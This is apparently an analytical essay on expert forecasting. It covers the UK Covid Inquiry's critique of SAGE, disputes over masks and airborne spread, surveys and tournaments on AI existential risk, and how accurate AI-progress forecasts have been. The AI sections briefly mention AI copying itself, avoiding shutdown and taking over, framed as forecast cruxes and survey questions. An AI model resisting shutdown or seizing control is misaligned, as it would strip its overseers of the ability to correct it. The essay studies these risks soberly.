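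Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The advisers themselves were slow to abandon containment, the attempt to stop the virus by tracing and isolating each case. According to the BBC, the report concluded that containment had failed by 12 March but that experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. This explanation is only partly convincing, because SPI-M-O had said on 2 March that sustained spread in the UK was highly likely. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for WHO, which Hallett considered wrong.

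Hallett's best-known finding is an estimate that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March rather than on 23 March (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) gives this as a 48% reduction, which implies about 48,000 deaths in the first wave, nearly double the number with the earlier lockdown. Infections that double every 3.3 days would have more than quadrupled in a week, so the estimate presumably allows for people already staying at home after the government advised them to on 16 March.

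Critics objected to the evidence behind the Inquiry's conclusions. A writer for the British opinion site UnHerd (2025) accused Hallett of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, argued that the report often accepted its premises without question. Carl Heneghan was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020. The statistician Simon Wood provided a more specific challenge. He worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded in 2021 that UK infections were probably already falling before 23 March. If Wood is right, voluntary changes in behaviour accounted for much of the reduction in transmission, and earlier advice might have saved many of the same lives without a legal order. The Inquiry accepts that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown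 shorter or unnecessary.

Nobody can check the figure of 23,000 directly, but the case for acting earlier doesn't depend on the exact number. When infections are growing quickly, almost any effective measure saves more lives if it starts a week sooner. It is much less certain whether that measure needed to be a lockdown.

### Masks and airborne spread

SAGE and WHO eventually corrected their case numbers as new data arrived. Disputes about masks and airborne spread lasted much longer, partly because the two sides disagreed about how much evidence they needed before acting.

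In April 2020, WHO advised that there was no evidence that masks protected healthy members of the public from respiratory viruses. It also worried that people who bought medical masks would leave too few for health workers, and that wearers would feel safer than they were. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and several colleagues argued in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that requiring evidence of protection was the wrong test in an emergency. Trials of masks were few and hard to interpret, but a cloth mask was cheap and did not use up hospital supplies. Greenhalgh and her colleagues thought even a modest chance of slowing the epidemic justified recommending cloth masks.

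The first standard is whether research has shown that an intervention works. The second is whether its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Committees with the same beliefs can reach different conclusions if they use different standards. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that masks would prevent 10,000 deaths. By the first standard, it has no good evidence that masks work. By the second, it should expect them to prevent 3,000 deaths and recommend them unless they would do more harm than that.

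The public often heard that masks did not work, when there was only a lack of good evidence that they did. On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, urged people on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public. He added that health workers needed them, which made many readers wonder why hospitals needed masks if they didn't work.

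A Danish trial later in 2020 shows the difference between lacking evidence that masks work and having evidence that they don't. About 1.8% of the people advised to wear surgical masks outside the home became infected, compared with 2.1% of those who received no such advice. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial therefore did not establish whether masks protected their wearers, and it did not test whether they protected other people.

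The US CDC recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April 2020. WHO followed on 5 June, advising governments to encourage masks where the virus was widespread and people could not keep their distance. England made face coverings compulsory on public transport on 15 June. In its new guidance, WHO still said that high-quality direct evidence was lacking. The research had changed much less than the advice, so WHO probably changed its position mainly because it applied a different standard of evidence.

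In the dispute about airborne spread, WHO and many national bodies held that the virus spread mainly by contact and in large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float across a room, so if they carry much of the infection, ventilation and close-fitting respirators matter a great deal. On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study airborne particles and how infections spread, published an appeal to take airborne spread seriously, supported by 237 other scientists. They pointed to outbreaks in poorly ventilated rooms, which large droplets could not easily explain.

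Morawska and Milton admitted that their evidence was incomplete, but noted that so was the evidence for large droplets and contaminated surfaces. That was their best point, because officials required much stronger proof of airborne spread than of the traditional explanation. Some infection specialists replied that the virus's reproduction number of two to three was far below that of measles, the classic airborne disease. This argument is weaker than it looks, since an average can hide a few people who each infect many others. SAGE had heard evidence of that pattern, from Japan, on 13 March.

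On 23 March 2020 SAGE commissioned work on how the virus dispersed in hospitals, so scientists advising the UK government treated the question as open. But the Inquiry's March 2026 report on healthcare found that UK hospital guidance had assumed spread by contact and droplets and failed to consider aerosols properly, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 3 report*. The Hazards Campaign (2026), which campaigns for safer workplaces, says the assumption stayed in official guidance for more than fifteen months, during which many health workers had only surgical masks.

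WHO changed its position gradually. In July 2020 it conceded that it could not rule out spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It listed aerosols among the routes of infection in spring 2021 and used the word "airborne" in its public advice that December. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the Inquiry's first recommendation on healthcare was for a "cautious approach to transmission risk". Many competent scientists made the forecasting error of underestimating aerosols, but presenting an unproved assumption as fact was a procedural error that made the underestimate harder to correct.

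### The committees' defence

The committees' strongest defence is the poor quality of their data. On 17 March 2020 the UK had recorded only 1,950 cases, with 87 in intensive care, and Whitty told the Inquiry that people find it hard to grasp how quickly such small numbers can grow. SAGE's modellers were using data that were five to seven days old. With a doubling time of 3.3 days, a count that old is only a quarter to a third of the current number, even if laboratories have found every case. SPI-M-O had warned on 2 March that accurate estimates would take weeks, not days, after the virus became widespread. As with the surveyed US experts, poor data are a better excuse for SAGE's central estimate than for its narrow range.

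A second valid defence is that committees only advise. Tedros and the UK's ministers made the decisions, and ministers could have acted on the warnings they received. But advisers' guesses about politics also influenced the advice. John Edmunds, an LSHTM modeller, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The government had not told the scientists clearly what it wanted to achieve. As a result, the most effective policy received too little analysis in early March, although nobody had decided against it.

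Many criticisms of the committees can fairly be accused of hindsight. People tend to remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who were wrong, whose views the consensus process also filtered out. It is fairer to judge a committee by what it could have written at the time. SAGE could not have known on 18 March that the doubling time was 3.3 days, but it could have given a range of three to seven days using only its own modellers' February estimate for Hubei and the figure it already had.

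## How far apart are experts on AI risk, and why?

In March 2020, two leading teams of modellers differed by a factor of about two over how many people an uncontrolled epidemic would kill in Britain. Experts on AI risk are much further apart. In 2023, two groups that had spent eight weeks studying each other's arguments put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference. The organisers recruited them because they disagreed, so their answers show how wide the debate is, and larger surveys are a better guide to typical opinion.

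### The spread among AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences took part in the October 2023 survey. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline and covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

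*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean to about three times the median, so two news reports could each fairly quote a different number and give quite different impressions.

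Kauk also asked 241 large language models the same question. Their average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence that the true figure is near 10%. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

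The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion could narrow such differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Next, they discussed the questions in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and revised their answers. The organisers then merged these teams so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments. Finally, each mixed team read another team's written reasoning and could revise again. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations.

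The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall in the world population below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports medians for extinction from any cause of 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. When seven people who answered exactly zero are excluded, the middle 90% of estimates for AI ran from about one in a million to 37%.

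Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing slow feedback, hastily written notes and large teams of near-anonymous usernames. One had wanted video calls to get deeper into the disagreements. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

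### A second attempt, with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up removed several of these obstacles. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for online discussions and video calls. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the concerned participants were all domain experts.

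| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

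"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. "Severe harm" was much broader and included a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not convincingly explain the disagreement.

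The bottom half of the table is more surprising. Both groups strongly expected very capable AI this century and gave similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years. But they disagreed by 405 years about when AI would become the main force shaping the future. The sceptics thought people would remain in charge for centuries after AI overtook them at most intellectual work, which would leave more time to notice and correct mistakes.

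### What the cruxes explained

Participants spent much of the project looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the median pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, could be expected to move 1.2 points closer, or about 5% of the gap, once they learned the answer.

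That is disappointing, but there is a mathematical limit on how much any crux can be expected to narrow the gap. Suppose the concerned group thinks there is a 60% chance that METR will find these capabilities. It would raise its estimate of catastrophe to 24% if METR does and lower it to 14% if not, which averages to its current 20%. The sceptics put the chance of the finding at 40%, and their estimate of catastrophe would stay below 1% either way. If the real chance is 50%, halfway between the two, the concerned group's estimate will fall to 19% on average, and the gap will shrink by about 5%.

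If both groups had put the chance of the finding at 60%, the concerned group's estimate would still average 20% afterwards. A crux can't be expected to narrow the gap unless the two sides disagree about how it will turn out. People who expect the same near future therefore have few ways to settle their dispute early. That seems to describe this debate, since the participants most and least concerned about AI in the 2022 tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions.

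The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, or giving AI systems aims that match what people want, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's views. Questions about the economy and many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes for both.

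One of the most informative questions was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. This makes sense, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that good evidence has turned up. This influence also means that opinions within a group are not independent, so twenty concerned experts may provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

### Agreement about smaller harms in 2026

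More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and members of the public answer for comparison. In the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction than specialists did, but their median for this much smaller harm was higher than the experts'.

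The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population (now more than 800 million people) within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

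In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected governments to respond with protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

Different expectations about the pace of AI can explain only part of the overall disagreement. Suppose these two scenarios were the only possibilities and two experts both accepted the median figures for 2100. If one gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 80%, their overall estimates would be 2.8% and 8.4%. Even if one were certain of rapid progress and the other certain it wouldn't happen, their estimates would be 10% and 2%, a fivefold difference. To differ by close to 160-fold, they must also disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

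The panel's experts and superforecasters hardly differ on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, while costing no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

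Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer on how important AI will be. The panel uses a scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast of AI's level in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap. Nine months of new developments may have done more to bring the two groups together than four months of argument did in the tournament. But people can agree that a technology will be as important as electricity and still disagree about whether it could kill everyone.

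### Different definitions

Some people seem to disagree because they are answering different questions. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes how extinction warnings from inside AI companies made personal estimates front-page news in September 2026. The first three estimates below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the others come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

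| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
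| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 25% | Takeover by AI with the wrong aims | By 2100 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, a research group | 75% | Catastrophe | None stated | AI development at full speed |

One person could hold both views in the last two rows, though they look contradictory. Someone who gives full-speed development a one-in-five chance, and puts the risk at 75% if it happens and 12.5% if it doesn't, has an overall estimate of 25%. Hubinger's and Williams's estimates are harder to reconcile, although they differ by less than the percentages suggest because Williams's is conditional.

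*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. If organisations and governments took no new measures specific to AI, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical new safeguards, the average stayed above 5% for every risk.

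These figures seem far more alarming than the 1% that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave for 2030 under rapid progress. Most of the difference could come from how the two surveys defined "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues applied the word to more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or similarly serious damage to things such as democracy and privacy. In the panel's survey, a $100 billion loss counted only as a "major harm event", and a catastrophe required over 800 times as many deaths. The Delphi figures are also means, while the panel's are medians, and among AI researchers in 2023 that choice alone made a threefold difference.

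Definitions also affect forecasts of timing. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement about AI, but that a great deal remains even when the definitions are clear. The adversarial collaboration supports this, since its two sides answered identical questions and still disagreed widely at the end.

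### Different facts and starting assumptions

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, key causes of the disagreement include different beliefs about how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. These are factual questions, but nobody has yet seen the systems they concern, so people answer them based on what they think is usually true.

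Rosenberg and colleagues also connect the dispute to wider differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species displacing less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both observations are accurate, but it is hard to decide which is the better guide to advanced AI. Specialists in January 2020 faced a similar choice between SARS and influenza as a model for the new virus.

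The choice also affects who seems to need the longer argument. Suppose extinction requires six things to go wrong, each with a 60% chance. All six then happen less than 5% of the time, and people naturally distrust a conclusion that a mistake at any step would break. The sceptics doubted arguments with many steps. If survival instead requires six safeguards to work, each with a 90% chance, at least one fails 47% of the time. According to one commenter on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group's account of its own position began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary left that point out.

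Another commenter argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The worry is reasonable, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and they are weaker evidence about an event with no precedent.

Differences in general outlook may also contribute to the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain why someone worries more about nuclear war, but a general belief about how fragile the world is could explain both worries. However, the risks are also causally linked in some ways, such as AI helping people make weapons.

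### Different values

Someone who expects a lower risk than others do may still want a stricter policy, because people differ in how much risk they would accept. A person who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% but would accept no more than 1% will want to slow AI development. A person who puts it at 20% but would accept 30% in exchange for cures and wealth will not.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked national security experts about this limit directly in a survey for the study it announced in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of those experts, 61% put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above their limit for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. The figure is useful to a government because it combines the experts' forecasts with their tolerance for risk, but for the same reason it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

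The same care is needed with a survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026. More than half of them favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some of those researchers may consider catastrophe unlikely but think even a small chance is unacceptable. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's spring survey, by contrast, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive. The next month, the panel's median expert put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62%, which is compatible with expecting a positive overall effect.

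Values can also affect what looks like a pure forecast. The Delphi study's severity scale put a million deaths at the same level as global democratic collapse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in seriousness to 100 million deaths. An expert who agrees may be unsure which level to choose, and their forecast will partly reflect that value judgment. The study asked separately who should be responsible for reducing each risk, and the experts mostly named governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

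### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

People who already worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so specialists' higher estimates may partly reflect who chose the field. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many consider AI one of the greatest dangers. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration came through referrals from that community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

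Selection can also work in the other direction. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but sceptics in every group could still have been more likely to refuse.

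In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve too fast for people to understand or control. The signatories may see evidence that outsiders lack, and their warning deserves more attention because they profit from the technology. But the statement included no probability, and employees who disagreed had no way to say so in it, so we can't tell from it what the typical employee thinks.

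Employers and training do not fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. To find out how much of the specialists' concern comes from what they have learned, a researcher would need to record students' estimates before they choose a field and again years later.

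## How accurate have forecasts about AI been so far?

Nobody can yet score the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction, but 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. These questions covered subjects such as clean energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The organisers reported on the participants' accuracy in September 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

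### AI and climate technology in the 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
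| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. If they were well calibrated, only about one in 43 of the events they gave that chance would happen. But the four results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all of them.

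Forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from optimism about technology in general.

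Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the first rule but not the second. The questions suited both rules, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

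### Before and after the tournament

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off, and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did. Sarma and colleagues give more detail, but the conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on either ranking.

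The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025, so its members had already seen several years of surprises in AI. Many of its questions are still open, but some outcomes have passed or nearly reached the panel's forecasts.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
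| Score on hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

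In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), only 23% of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of at least 90% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the record for the length of software tasks doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was open, so the forecast for the end of the year almost came true before the survey closed.

The programming result is less certain than the others. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The top model had solved five (33%), but earlier models had solved three between them (20%). Both figures were above the 14% that the median expert had forecast for 2026.

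The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that AI experts had done better. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd was a panel member who scored his own forecasts as well as others', and he chose which forecasts to review, so his review is a less systematic test than the tournament.

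On at least one question, superforecasters expected AI to progress sooner than experts or the public did: when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found ten professionals ahead of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus, but the margin could easily be chance. AI may therefore beat superforecasters earlier than they expected.

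### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's estimates, made in August and September 2025, of the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The experts' medians were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives more exact figures for 2030 of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

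A year after the survey, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

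Earlier forecasts were even further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, according to Todd. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question was stricter because it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

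An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the panel's 2030 forecast is not a clear failure by itself. The experts' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high estimates often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates often argued, wrongly, that the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI could not produce.

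Other experts gave low estimates because of how the question defines a solved problem. A problem counts only once the Clay institute considers it solved, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For this reason, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's research, gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The prizes are still unclaimed, and OpenAI has said it will not seek one.

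The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the experts' forecast of 10% will have an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would find a solution by then, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. The dates of the proofs are a better test of how well the panel understood AI's mathematical ability than the date of a prize.

### Forecasts for 2025 that came close

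A survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, produced much better forecasts. Its 421 respondents predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
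|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

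The intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. By comparison, UK experts surveyed in April 2020 gave ranges that were meant to contain the outcome 75% of the time but did so only 44% of the time. However, the 77% figure is based on only seven outcomes, regardless of how many people forecast each one, and fewer than 40% of respondents gave usable intervals.

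Some of the accuracy was also lucky. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI released its o3 model, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The two errors largely cancelled in the combined median.

Opinion has moved both towards and away from faster progress. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly all the forecasters tracked pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Many of them had apparently overreacted to a year of slower progress.

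### The errors of 2020 and of AI forecasting

Most of the AI errors were underestimates, as in March 2020, when US experts' forecasts of confirmed COVID-19 cases were far too low. The cause is probably similar too, since both groups seem to have underestimated compound growth. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's assumptions about spending on training AI with Epoch AI's. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by 6–11% a year. The experts' range was not much better, at 6–20%, while Epoch AI's was 34–91%. Over three years, spending would multiply by 1.2 to 1.4 at the superforecasters' rates and by 2.4 to 7 at Epoch AI's.

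The revenue forecasts for 2025 went wrong in a similar way. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey also gave them a starting figure that was several months old, much as SAGE's modellers worked from outdated counts.

Forecasters who extend a trend have to decide which trend to extend. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old rate and the new one, but it continued at the faster rate. He also underestimated small gains on benchmarks. When a score is growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial on an ordinary chart.

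Raising every technology forecast would not work either, because it would have made the forecasts for hydrogen, carbon capture, SWE-bench Verified and public concern less accurate. Even within AI, progress has been uneven. In mid-August, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions for 2026 and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, but video was roughly on track and no AI had organised a wedding.

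### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions therefore gave no reason to trust low estimates of catastrophic risk over high ones, or the reverse.

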